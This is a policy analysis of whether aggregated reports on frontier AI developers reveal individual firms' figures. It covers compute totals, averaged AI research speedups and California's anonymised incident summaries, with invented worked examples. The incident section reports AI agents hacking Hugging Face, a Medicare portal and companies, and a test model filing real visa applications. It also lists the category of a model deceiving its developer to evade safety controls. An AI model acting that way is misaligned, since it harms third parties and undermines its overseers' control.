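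Texas is furthest along in collecting data from data centres. Its grid operator, ERCOT, sent data-centre projects more than 250 questions about energy, water and other matters, and 95 percent responded. ERCOT promised to publish only an aggregate report, then asked the developers of more than 400 projects whether it could also release their individual answers. By 3 December the developers of six projects were willing, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT thought developers might object to giving exact coordinates, so it offered to publish only the county. But many counties have only one large site, so naming the county can still identify it.

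The European Union has the most established data collection. Under the European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment report their energy use and other measures to a European database every year. The first reports were due in September 2024 and the third round in May 2026. The Commission publishes aggregates for each member state and for the Union, but keeps the figures for individual sites confidential. A small member state may have few sites large enough to report, so its national figure carries the same risk as Wyoming's.

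As they stand, none of these collections would give a total for frontier AI developers. To get one, an agency would have to separate out their sites, which would again leave only a handful of contributors.

### What outsiders can already estimate

Epoch AI estimates the computing power that went into individual models. When a developer has disclosed how many chips it used and for how long, the calculation is simple. Otherwise, Epoch works from whatever is available, including how well the model performs. In its documentation, Epoch grades these estimates by confidence. It expects the most confident estimates to be right to within a factor of about three, and the most speculative to within a factor of about thirty.

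Epoch estimates the power capacity of large AI data centres from satellite images, building permits and company statements. Cooling equipment is a useful clue because it sits outdoors, where satellites can photograph it, and its capacity has to match the heat the chips give off. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (2026) puts Colossus 2, the largest one operating in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. Elon Musk's AI company owns Colossus 2, so the estimate also applies to a named firm.

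The Harvard-led study shows how uncertain estimates from such evidence can be. The team took 675 candidate sites from a data vendor and confirmed 403 using satellite images and maps of building outlines. It then multiplied each site's maximum capacity by the hours in a year and an assumed utilization rate, according to Tom's Hardware's *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 Terawatts of electricity*. The central estimate was 82 terawatt-hours for the year to April 2025. The range was 68 to 99 terawatt-hours, or 17 percent below to 21 percent above the central estimate, according to The Vanguard USA's *Study*.

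That range reflects only the assumption about how much of their capacity the sites use. The 403 sites have an average capacity of 39.9 megawatts and would have used about 141 terawatt-hours if they had run at full capacity all year, so the central figure corresponds to 58 percent of capacity and the ends of the range to 48 and 70 percent. The study may also have missed sites. Its 142 Virginia data centres account for about 15 percent of the state's electricity sales, while the state's largest supplier, Dominion Energy, estimated that data centres of all kinds bought 28 percent of the electricity its Virginia subsidiary sold last year, according to Grist's *Data centers' electricity use is soaring*.

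Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, multiplied planned shipments of computing equipment by the electricity each device would use. They projected that data centres would use 11.8 percent of US electricity in 2030, with scenarios from 9.5 to 15.3 percent. The projection covers the whole country and has no figures for individual firms.

Company spending plans give precise figures for individual firms, but they measure money rather than computing power. Alphabet, Google's parent, expected to spend \$195 billion to \$205 billion in 2026, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (2026). That range is 2.5 percent either side of its midpoint. But the money also pays for buildings and for computing that Google sells to other companies, and a developer that rents chips from another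 company may have little capital spending of its own.

Outsiders can estimate how much computing power a firm has installed more accurately than how much it uses. A published total of installed computing power would often repeat what satellite images already show, so readers would learn more from a total of computing power used.

### What a total adds to public estimates

In the earlier invented industry, developers A to E have 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5 units of computing power, and their total of 100 easily passes the p-percent rule. But suppose that public estimates, also invented, put the three smallest firms at 20 ± 4, 10 ± 2 and 5 ± 1, where the margins are outer limits.

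B subtracts its own 25 and the three estimates from the total:

$$100 - 25 - 20 - 10 - 5 = 40.$$

If all three estimates are wrong in the same direction, the errors add up to 7, so A has between 33 and 47 units, or 40 ± 17.5 percent.

If the public already knew A's figure to within 10 percent, or 36 to 44, B would learn nothing about A from the total. If public estimates of A were as loose as 20 to 60, B's range would shrink from 40 units to 14. The total is informative about A only when the public estimate of A is worse than about 17 percent. This threshold depends on the reader:

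| Invented reader | Knowledge of B to E | Range for A from the total | The total helps if the public estimate of A is worse than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Estimates of all four, each within 20 percent | 28 to 52 | 30 percent |
| B | Its own figure, estimates of C, D and E | 33 to 47 | 17.5 percent |
| State service with stolen figures for B and C | Exact figures for B and C, estimates of D and E | 37 to 43 | 7.5 percent |

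The total helps much less in estimating the smaller firms. Suppose the public estimate of A is 40 ± 8. To estimate C, B has to subtract the estimates for A, D and E, whose errors add up to 11. The result is 20 ± 11, which is less precise than the public estimate of 20 ± 4. The same method would give 5 ± 14 for E.

Poor estimates of the smaller firms also protect A. If outsiders knew C, D and E only to within a factor of three, the accuracy of Epoch's better estimates of training runs, those three firms together could have anywhere from 12 to 105 units. B could conclude only that A has at most 63. A is most exposed when the smaller firms are easy to estimate and A is not, as might happen if the smaller firms published their figures to impress investors. Such disclosures would also help B estimate A's past figures. If C announced that it had 20 units last year, B could use last year's total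 to narrow its range for A to between 37 and 43.

The 17.5 percent threshold is based on the assumption that errors in the estimates are unrelated to any error in the estimate of A. That may be too optimistic, because analysts often apply one assumption to every firm, as the Harvard-led team did with how hard data centres run. Suppose that analysts underestimate every developer by 20 percent, putting A, C, D and E at 32, 16, 8 and 4, which add up to 60. B knows from the total that the true sum is 75, so it can multiply each estimate by 75/60, or 1.25, to get the correct figures of 40, 20, 10 and 5.

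In this case, outsiders can work out the smallest firm's figure from the total as precisely as the largest's, even though E had only 5 units and counts as well hidden under the usual tests. In practice, errors in outsiders' estimates would be partly shared across firms and partly specific to each, so the correction would help but would not be exact. The pq rule is based only on how accurate those estimates are, but an agency deciding whether to publish would also need to know how outsiders make them.

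### When one firm announces a pause

Readers can use public events to identify which firm caused a change in a total. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), the company paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models in late September and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

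Suppose a regulator publishes a quarterly total of the computing power that A to E use for training. In another invented example, they use 28, 11, 6, 4 and 1 units in the first quarter, a total of 50. The next quarter, A announces that it stopped all training for two of the 13 weeks, which reduces its use to 23.7 units. B's use grows by half a unit, as does the combined use of C, D and E. The new total is 46.7.

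The announcement lets B attribute the fall to A, since otherwise C could have cut back instead. The total dropped by 3.3 units although B's own use rose by 0.5, so the other four firms' combined use fell by 3.8. If B expects that C, D and E together grew by between 0 and 1 unit, then A's use fell by between 3.8 and 4.8.

B can also estimate A's normal quarterly use, because it knows how long the pause lasted. If stopping for two weeks out of 13 reduced A's use by 3.8 to 4.8 units, A's normal quarterly use is 6.5 times as much, or between 25 and 31 units. The true figure is 28. B needed no public figure for the size of any firm, only the dates of A's pause and a rough idea of how fast the smaller firms were growing. Differencing usually isolates a firm that joins or leaves the group, but here it worked even though A was in both totals.

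OpenAI's pauses would have been harder to detect from industry totals. They covered only some kinds of work on some models, and a company can use idle chips for something else. If OpenAI had used those chips to serve customers, the total computing power in use might not have changed. The total installed would not have changed either, because the chips were still there.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post of 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks. A quarterly total would have combined the effects of this pause and its rival's, making each harder for outsiders to identify. It would have hidden the companies' pauses less well from each other, since each company could subtract its own reduction.

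Publishing less often is a simpler protection. In the invented example, A's pause removed 4.3 units from a quarterly total of about 50. Over a year, the total would be about 200, and the uncertainty about the other four firms' growth could easily exceed 4.3 units. This kind of inference would have been much easier from the Commerce Department's quarterly reports than from EIA's yearly survey.

A new data centre affects industry totals for longer than a pause does. Satellite images show roughly when a large site starts operating, and a quarterly total of installed computing power would rise at the same time. If only one site opened that quarter, readers could attribute most of the rise to its owner and use it to correct their estimate of the site's size. A yearly total would protect the owner only if other developers had also opened large sites that year, or expanded existing ones by amounts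 that outsiders could not measure.

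## Averages of AI research speedups

Two developers with the same computing power may get very different amounts of research out of it. As AI systems take over more of the coding and experimenting, governments also want to know how much faster the research is going. An average of the developers' speedups could show this without naming anyone, but only a handful of developers would contribute to it, and they don't yet agree on what to measure.

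### What a speedup measures

Nobody can observe how fast a developer's research would have gone without AI, so developers have to estimate their speedups, usually by asking their staff. Anthropic used a staff survey as evidence in a February 2026 risk report. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its sample size, how it framed its questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to them.

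METR ran a larger survey of its own between February and April 2026, with 349 technical workers. Their median estimate of how much faster AI made their tasks was 3 times. Their median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR had expected a gap, because people do more of the tasks that AI speeds up. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken a long time by hand but matters little to the project. METR considers value closer to what matters, which is how much more an employee contributes to AI progress.

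Even the lower answers may be too high. In a METR study from early 2025, people overestimated AI's effect on how long their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average. In the new survey, METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could see the work of two, and was confident that both were exaggerating.

Each researcher's gain may also be larger than the company's. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, people at Anthropic now struggle to review code as fast as its AI model Claude writes it. This illustrates Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process helps only as much as the remaining parts allow. If coding took 40 percent of a hypothetical project's time and AI made it eight times faster, the project would take 60 + 5 = 65 percent of its former time, a speedup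 of 1.54.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

In its June 2026 post *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argued that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published several internal figures, but none of the three best known measures a speedup.

| Published figure | What it counts | Why it isn't a speedup |
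|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 8 times as much merged code per day as in 2021 to 2024 | Lines of code | Much of the extra code may be worth less than the old code |
| Anthropic: Claude "leads" 26 percent of AI research and development | Share of work at a given level of automation | A share of the work doesn't give its pace |
| OpenAI: 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday | Running time of AI agents | Agents may be slow, need correcting or do work that nobody would otherwise have done |

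Outsiders have tried to estimate a speedup from the code figure. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, assumed that each line of code was as good and as concise as before 2025. Under several standard economic models, he found that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He presents this as his own opinion and says that others at METR disagree. An earlier post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, includes a guess that engineers would gain less than a factor of two even if AI wrote 90 percent of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how valuable the extra lines are, which can't be determined from the published figure.

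The 26 percent comes from the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which the company introduced on 17 September 2026. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index rates research tasks on a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is involved. At AL3, AI does large chunks of the work under close direction, and at AL4 it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, more than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5. In February, less than 1 percent was at AL4.

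Anthropic based its estimate on internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged that companies have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objected to any measure of the share of work that AI does, because having AI changes what work a company takes on.

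OpenAI's figure comes from its post *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026). By mid-August, the median researcher, ranked by use of AI agents, was using more than \$600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices. Over the previous six months, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI expects research to speed up by less than such figures might suggest, partly because researchers also need computing power for experiments.

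OpenAI used a different Epoch AI system, which sorts research by type of task. An industry average of the two companies' figures, 26 percent and 3.1, would therefore be meaningless.

Ratios like these don't reveal a company's size, but a reader can combine them to work out how the company divides its chips. OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models on 7 August. It reported that in the following week, the chips allocated to these models for one kind of training fell by 59.2 percent, while the chips allocated to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the fall. A 17.2 percent rise can only offset 85 percent of a 59.2 percent fall if the other models started with about 2.9 times as many chips. Astra models therefore had about a quarter of the chips doing this work before the restriction. The figures also show that OpenAI mostly moved the freed chips to other research.

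### Who wants wider reporting

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and what follows from it. They advise governments to set up confidential reporting, "potentially in the form of industry-wide aggregates". They consider four measures promising for this:

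- how AI is involved in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to start a large training run;
- how often AI systems try to subvert research, for example by sabotaging experiments;
- how companies divide their computing power between activities;
- how much of their research spending goes on computing.

They would share some measures only with auditors or key government decision makers. They rate data on computing use as highly sensitive because it "reveals both absolute resource levels relative to competitors and R&D productivity".

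Staff's self-reported speedups are not on the list for confidential reporting. Chan and colleagues rate these figures as low in sensitivity because they are subjective and give competitors little useful information. Reliable figures would be more sensitive, because they would help rivals predict how soon a developer's next model might arrive and help an intelligence service choose which developer to steal from.

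The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, is more in favour of publishing. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) recommended that developers publicly share measures of how they use AI in research, including the tasks they delegate, how often people review the results and how quickly their models improve. They consider commercial and geopolitical concerns "manageable". They argue that leading companies in the US and China probably already understand most of the general technical findings, and that the public importance of what each company is doing to automate research outweighs commercial sensitivity. They make an exception for some breakthroughs that foreign companies don't know about, and think some information may be suitable only for the US government. They don't want a law requiring developers to share these measures.

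OpenAI wants a law requiring developers to publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself. In the meantime, it plans to keep publishing, while balancing this against "the need to protect security and proprietary information". It did not say which figures it would hold back. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, and wrote that "the public needs more information" (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*).

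If some developers published their own speedups, an average would protect the others' figures less. Chan and colleagues expect companies with strong results on tests of AI's research ability to publish them for marketing and recruiting, while weak results may go unreported.

### Testing an average as if it were a total

Suppose the five developers from the earlier examples report the following figures. The figures are invented, and A's speedup of 3.1 is unrelated to OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays.

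| Invented developer | Share of research staff (percent) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 3.1 |
| B | 25 | 2.0 |
| C | 20 | 1.5 |
| D | 10 | 1.4 |
| E | 5 | 1.2 |

The five speedups have a mean of 1.84 and a median of 1.5. The mean easily passes the usual tests, which a regulator could apply to the sum of 9.2. A accounts for 34 percent of the sum, well under a 60 percent limit. B can subtract its own 2.0 from the sum and estimate A at 7.2, which is 132 percent too high.

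These tests are too lenient because they allow for contributions as low as zero. A speedup of 1 means that AI makes no difference, and a developer whose AI tools slowed it down would presumably stop using them. B can therefore subtract at least 1 for each of C, D and E, which lowers its upper limit for A from 7.2 to 4.2, 35 percent above A's actual speedup.

The error can be much smaller. Suppose one developer reports 5 and the other four report 1. The sum is 9, and the leader's share is 56 percent, still under the limit. A developer at 1 can estimate the leader at 8, which is 60 percent too high, so the mean also passes the p-percent rule at $p = 15$. But if that developer also subtracts 1 for each of the other three, it gets exactly 5. A regulator could prevent this by testing only the part of each speedup above 1. In this example, the leader would account for all of that excess, so the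 mean would fail.

A plain average also gives each developer a fifth of the weight, whatever its size. If E's speedup rose from 1.2 to 3.1, the mean would rise by 0.38, although E has only 5 percent of the industry's researchers. Weighting by research staff solves this. In the example, the weighted average is 2.24, and the same change at E would raise it by only about 0.1. If each developer measures its speedup in working time, the weighted average also means that for every hour the industry's researchers worked, they would have needed 2.24 hours without AI.

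However, the weights make A's figure easier to find, because A now accounts for 55 percent of the sum. Chan and colleagues note that outsiders can get headcounts from public sources such as LinkedIn. B can therefore multiply 2.24 by 100 to get 224, subtract its own 25 × 2.0 = 50, and subtract at least 35 for C, D and E. This leaves at most 139 for A, whose weight is 40, so A's speedup is at most 3.48. That estimate is only 12 percent above A's true figure, compared with 35 percent under the plain average, so it is too close for $p = 15$. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology advises testing the weights of a weighted average, but that test would not reveal this problem, because shares of 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5 pass comfortably.

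### Working back from a mean and a median

Suppose the regulator publishes the plain mean of 1.84 and the median of 1.5. D and B have mentioned their speedups of 1.4 and 2.0 in public statements, and E knows its own 1.2. E can find both of the remaining figures in two steps:

1. The five speedups add up to 5 × 1.84 = 9.2. E subtracts 1.2, 1.4 and 2.0, so A and C have 4.6 between them.
2. The median, 1.5, is one developer's exact figure. That developer isn't E, D or B, so it must be A or C. The other must have 4.6 − 1.5 = 3.1.

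Most of the disclosure comes from the median. With only the mean, E would know that A's and C's figures add up to 4.6 and that neither is below 1, so the higher one could be anything from 2.3 to 3.6.

Rounding the published figures gives only limited protection. If the regulator publishes a mean of 1.8 and a median of 1.5, each rounded to one decimal place, the true mean lies between 1.75 and 1.85, so the five speedups add up to between 8.75 and 9.25. E subtracts the three it knows and finds that A's and C's add up to between 4.15 and 4.65. One of these two is the median, between 1.45 and 1.55, so the other is between 2.60 and 3.20. The midpoint, 2.9, is only 6 percent below the true figure. If D and B had also rounded their public statements to one decimal place, the range would widen only to between 2.50 and 3.30.

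An outsider who has read the statements by B and D can also do this. Subtracting their figures from 9.2 leaves 5.8 for the other three developers, one of whom has 1.5. The remaining two therefore total 4.3. Since 1.5 is the median, one of them has at most 1.5 and the other has between 2.8 and 3.3.

### Working out whose figure it is

E now knows that one of A and C has a speedup of 3.1 and the other 1.5, but not which is which. E needs only a little outside information to match them to the figures, because there are only two candidates and the figures are far apart. If an analyst showed from public data that A's speedup was above 2, as Kwa argued for Anthropic, A would have to be the developer at 3.1.

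Rougher evidence might also be enough. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post, used published capability scores to argue that Anthropic had made about half a year's normal progress in two months. Such estimates are uncertain. Fist and colleagues note that Anthropic's own benchmarking pointed to faster growth in capabilities with its recent Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. A developer may also progress faster because it bought more chips. But a reader deciding which company is at 1.5 and which is at 3.1 needs only a good reason to think that one is well ahead, not a precise estimate. A developer's published figures on how many agents it runs could provide that reason, even though nobody can convert them into a speedup.

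The regulator could also reveal A's and C's figures by publishing the weighted average beside the plain one. If A has 3.1 and C has 1.5, the weighted average is 2.24. If they are the other way round, it is 1.92. E can tell these cases apart with only a rough idea of how many researchers each company employs. If E knows the exact staff shares, it doesn't need the median, because the two averages give it two equations for two unknowns.

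### Other ways to publish the index

The table below compares several designs for the same five invented speedups. In each case the reader is E, who knows 1.2, 1.4 and 2.0 and assumes that no speedup is below 1.

| What the regulator publishes (invented) | What E learns about the highest speedup, 3.1 |
|---|---|
| Mean of 1.84 | Between 2.3 and 3.6 |
| Mean of 1.84 and median of 1.5 | Exactly 3.1 |
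| Mean of 1.8 and median of 1.5, each rounded to one decimal place | Between 2.60 and 3.20 |
| Mean of 2 and median of 1.5, each rounded to the nearest half | Between 2.40 and 5.65 |
| Only that the mean is between 1.5 and 2 | Between 2.0 and 4.4 |
| Only that three developers are below 2 and two are at 2 or above | 2 or more |
| Maximum of 3.1 | Exactly 3.1 |

Publishing the maximum is the worst choice. It gives everyone the leader's exact figure, even readers with no other information, and hides only the leader's identity. It also shows every other developer how far behind the leader it is, which the ban on rankings in the Agri Stats settlement is meant to prevent. A regulator might still want to know the maximum, since the developer whose research is speeding up most may be the one that needs attention, but it could get the figure from the confidential reports without publishing it.

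A broad band for the mean protects the leader much better, but the public learns less from it. If the mean rose from 1.55 to 1.95 over a year, the published band wouldn't change, even though research at the average developer would have become a quarter faster. If the mean rose only from 1.98 to 2.02, the band would change and readers might think something important had happened. They could also infer that the mean was close to 2 in both years if they knew speedups normally change slowly.

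The number of developers matters too. Suppose that only A, C and E report, with speedups of 3.1, 1.5 and 1.2. The mean is 1.93, so the three figures add up to 5.8. If the regulator also publishes the median of 1.5, A and E can each work out the other two figures without any company statements. C's own figure is the median, so C can't find the others exactly, but it can tell that the highest is between 2.8 and 3.3. The index would still meet a rule requiring at least three developers to report.

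A sixth developer adds only limited protection. Suppose that F joins the original five with a speedup of 1.7, so that the mean is about 1.82 and the speedups add up to 10.9. The median of six figures is halfway between the third and the fourth. Here it is 1.6, so those two add up to 3.2. E subtracts the three figures it knows from the total and finds that A, C and F add up to 6.3. If two of these three are the middle figures, the remaining one is exactly 3.1. The only alternative is that D's 1.4 is the third lowest, in which case the highest could be anything from 3.1 to 3.5. It is harder for E to tell which company has the highest figure, because there are now three candidates.

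### When developers measure differently

All these calculations recover developers' reported speedups, which may be far from the true ones. If A reported how much faster its staff worked while the others reported how much more value they produced, A might look like the leader only because it answered a different question. In METR's survey, the same people gave a median of 3 for speed and between 1.4 and 2 for value, a gap almost as wide as the range of the invented index. A rival that recovered A's 3.1 might badly misjudge A's research.

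Different definitions therefore make individual developers' figures somewhat harder to infer, but they make the average less accurate just as much. If A had reported a value figure of 1.6, the mean would have been 1.54 instead of 1.84, with no change in anyone's research. Chan and colleagues warn that combining or comparing measures across companies could be misleading without standard methods, particularly for surveys about productivity. Neither the regulator nor the reader can allow for the error from differing definitions because nobody knows its size, whereas a regulator that adds random noise knows how much it has added.

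Differences in how firms measure speedups also hide changes less well than levels. If firm A uses the same method every year and a rival works out from the averages that A reported a speedup of 3.1 one year and 4.0 the next, the rival learns that A's measure rose by 29 percent. That may be more useful to the rival than either figure, because it suggests that A's research is still accelerating.

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want more comparable measurements across companies. METR recommends defining the central question more carefully, asking about value, and surveying managers or people who study productivity, who may have a more realistic view than the researchers. If developers all did this, the average would become more useful, and so would any one developer's figure that a rival worked out from it. So a regulator that is trying to improve the measurements can't also rely on their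 poor quality to protect developers.

Developers may also change their answers if they expect others to identify them. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate how far they have automated research for fear of government intervention. They suggest that outside organisations could check the results or run the surveys themselves, using the same method in every company. Such an organisation would hold the exact figures of every developer it surveyed, making it an attractive target for spies.

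## Pooled AI reports by governments: California's incident summaries and the UK trends report

From 2027, California must publish a yearly summary that pools serious AI incidents without naming the developers involved. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published charts that pooled results from unnamed models. The main risk is that readers could identify the developers by comparing either publication with news reports and model release dates.

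### What developers must tell California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The act defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than $10^{26}$ operations, the same threshold as in the Commerce Department's proposal. A large frontier developer also had more than \$500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

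Every frontier developer must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), these include:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) that results in death or injury;
- loss of control of a model that results in death or injury;
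- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get around safety controls.

A risk counts as catastrophic if it involves chemical or biological weapons, at least 50 deaths, or theft or damage worth over \$1 billion, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

Under the act's reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, each report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved a model the developer was using internally. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. Large developers must also send the Office summaries of how they have assessed catastrophic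 risks from internal use, normally every three months.

The public cannot obtain any of these documents through records requests. The Office may pass incident reports to legislators, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but even legislators may receive versions with trade secrets blacked out, according to CalMatters (2025).

### What the state may publish

The public will instead get a yearly report, starting on 1 January 2027, with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents that the Office has reviewed. The Office must leave out anything that would endanger public safety or US national security, or that "would compromise the trade secrets or cybersecurity of a frontier developer". The yearly report covers only incidents, so the summaries about internal use stay confidential.

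The act lets the Office decide how to make the information anonymous and sets no minimum count of incidents or developers. The Office does not appear to have published a method or a minimum either. Its web page on the act, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, explains how to submit reports but not how staff will combine them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the act into practice, describes how to triage incident information as one of the early choices that will shape California's management of AI risk for years.

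California's first report had not appeared by August 2026. The entry *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* in the state's register of reports that agencies owe the legislature gave a due date of 1 January 2027 and showed nothing filed. Cal OES's own list, *Reports to the Legislature*, did not include the report either.

The group of developers behind the count could also change without readers knowing. The Office may accept a federal reporting standard as equivalent to California's, even one that doesn't require developers to report anything to California. A developer that chose the federal standard could then drop out of the state's count. A federal process may be coming. In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI developers to disclose incidents immediately and put a senior Pentagon official in charge of designing a way to do so (Hoefer, 2026, *The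 Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

### Why rare incidents are hard to hide

California's first report may contain no incidents. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, state officials said the attack fell below the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In late November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that no AI breakout so far had clearly met that threshold.

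A total of zero reveals every developer's exact figure, because no developer can have a negative count. It still passes the p-percent rule, because both sides of that test are zero. The disclosure would probably do little harm unless readers thought some developer should have reported an incident.

A total of one incident is more sensitive. If five developers must report, each of the four that didn't report it can narrow the source to the other four. If the news has already covered an incident of the right kind, anyone can narrow it to the developer in that story.

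More generally, suppose the Office counts $T$ incidents and the public already knows about $K$ of them. The remaining

$$U = T - K$$

are incidents that no developer has announced. If $U$ is zero, readers know every developer's count. If $U$ is small, a developer can subtract its own unannounced incidents and may find that its rivals had only one or two. A total of computing power hides each firm's figure behind the other firms' figures, but most developers may have no incidents to hide anyone else's behind. Rounding doesn't help either, since rounding to the nearest five would turn two incidents into none and three into five.

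### Matching entries to the news

Readers can match incidents by type and date even if the developer's name is missing. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had been meant to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, according to Hoefer. An entry that omitted the developer's name but mentioned a model under test, a government website and those two months would identify Anthropic. Fischer and Presta describe two other incidents that would be just as easy to recognise, in which an OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal and Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it.

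Delaying publication makes it easier to match incidents to firms. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach, and Google took nearly two months to tell the public about Gemini. Readers would know more when a report came out the following January than when one came out within weeks. With the Agri Stats reports, by contrast, delay gave processors less chance to react to a rival's move.

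In this invented example, five developers, A to E, report six incidents in a year, and the Office publishes each incident's month, its kind, and whether it involved internal use. D is reading the table. The news has covered an injury that B's model caused in April and another that followed the theft of C's model weights in June. A announced an injury in its own laboratory in September and postponed a product launch in June without giving a reason.

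| Invented month | Kind of incident | Internal use | Whose incident D thinks it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Deception | Yes | D's own |
| April | Loss of control | No | B's, from the news |
| June | Deception | Yes | Probably A's, given the postponed launch |
| June | Stolen weights | No | C's, from the news |
| September | Loss of control | Yes | A's, from its announcement |
| November | Deception | Yes | A's, B's, C's or E's |

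D learns little from the three incidents that were already public, except that the Office treated them as critical. If one of them had been missing, D could have concluded that the developer hadn't reported it, the Office hadn't yet reviewed it, or the Office didn't think it qualified.

The June deception incident is the serious disclosure because A never announced it. D's inference could be wrong, since companies postpone launches for many reasons. But D only needs to be confident enough to act, for instance by telling a shared customer that A is having trouble controlling its models.

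Detailed entries are easy to match because they rarely resemble each other. Twelve months, four kinds of incident and a yes or no for internal use make 96 possible combinations. If incidents were spread evenly over these, any six would all differ about 85 percent of the time. Real incidents would cluster more, but a short description of each would make up for that by adding more identifying detail. The Office could collect all of this in confidence and publish far less.

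### A coarser version of the same table

Suppose the Office drops the months and the column on internal use, and merges the kinds into two.

| Invented incidents | Number in the year |
|---|---|
| With death or injury | 3 |
| Without death or injury | 3 |

D can still match the first row to A, B and C, because the news covered exactly three injuries. In the second row, D subtracts its own incident and finds that its rivals had two unannounced ones. There are ten ways to divide two incidents among four developers, and without a month, A's postponed launch is no longer a useful clue.

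Even with the categories merged, D can conclude that both of its rivals' incidents involved deception. Theft of weights and loss of control count only if someone is hurt, so the second row can contain only deception and catastrophic harm without casualties, such as a billion-dollar theft, and the news would have covered any such harm.

If the Office published only the total of six, D could still subtract its own incident and the three from the news to get two. It would be less sure of the answer, because it couldn't tell whether the Office had counted all three public incidents.

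Adding the number of developers that had incidents would help the public see whether the problem was widespread. In this example, though, all five did, so D would learn from the figure that each rival had at least one incident. Since E had none in the news, one of the two unannounced incidents must be E's, which cuts the ten possible divisions to four. A count of developers is most revealing when it is zero or includes everyone, because readers then know whether each developer had an incident.

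The coarser versions also withhold useful information from the public. Without months, readers can't see whether incidents are becoming more frequent or tend to follow the release of a new model. Without the column on internal use, they can't see that four of the six incidents involved models that developers were using themselves, and outsiders have few other ways to learn of such incidents. If the Office publishes only the total, readers can't tell theft, which calls for better security, from deception, which calls for better control of the model. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces findings in which legislators said mandatory reporting was needed to give "the government and the public" timely and accurate information. With the coarser versions, the government would still get that information from the confidential reports, but the public would get much less.

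### If California widens the definition

California may soon collect many more reports. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the recent hacks, according to CalMatters. The governor's press release of 18 November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), includes expanded incident reporting among the resulting recommendations. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), recommends also covering near misses and incidents during training and testing.

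More reports would better protect each developer's figures, but only to the extent that the extra incidents are not already public. In another invented example, the Office counts 30 incidents, 20 of which have been in the news, and D had two of the other ten. Its four rivals had the remaining eight, which they could have divided in 165 ways instead of ten. If all 30 had been in the news, the larger total would not add any protection.

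Including near misses could make it harder to tell which firm is behind a report, because many near misses never reach the news. But developers may be slow to volunteer them if they expect rivals to identify the firm responsible. GovAI suggests trying "safe harbor" arrangements that would give developers some legal protection for reporting early and candidly.

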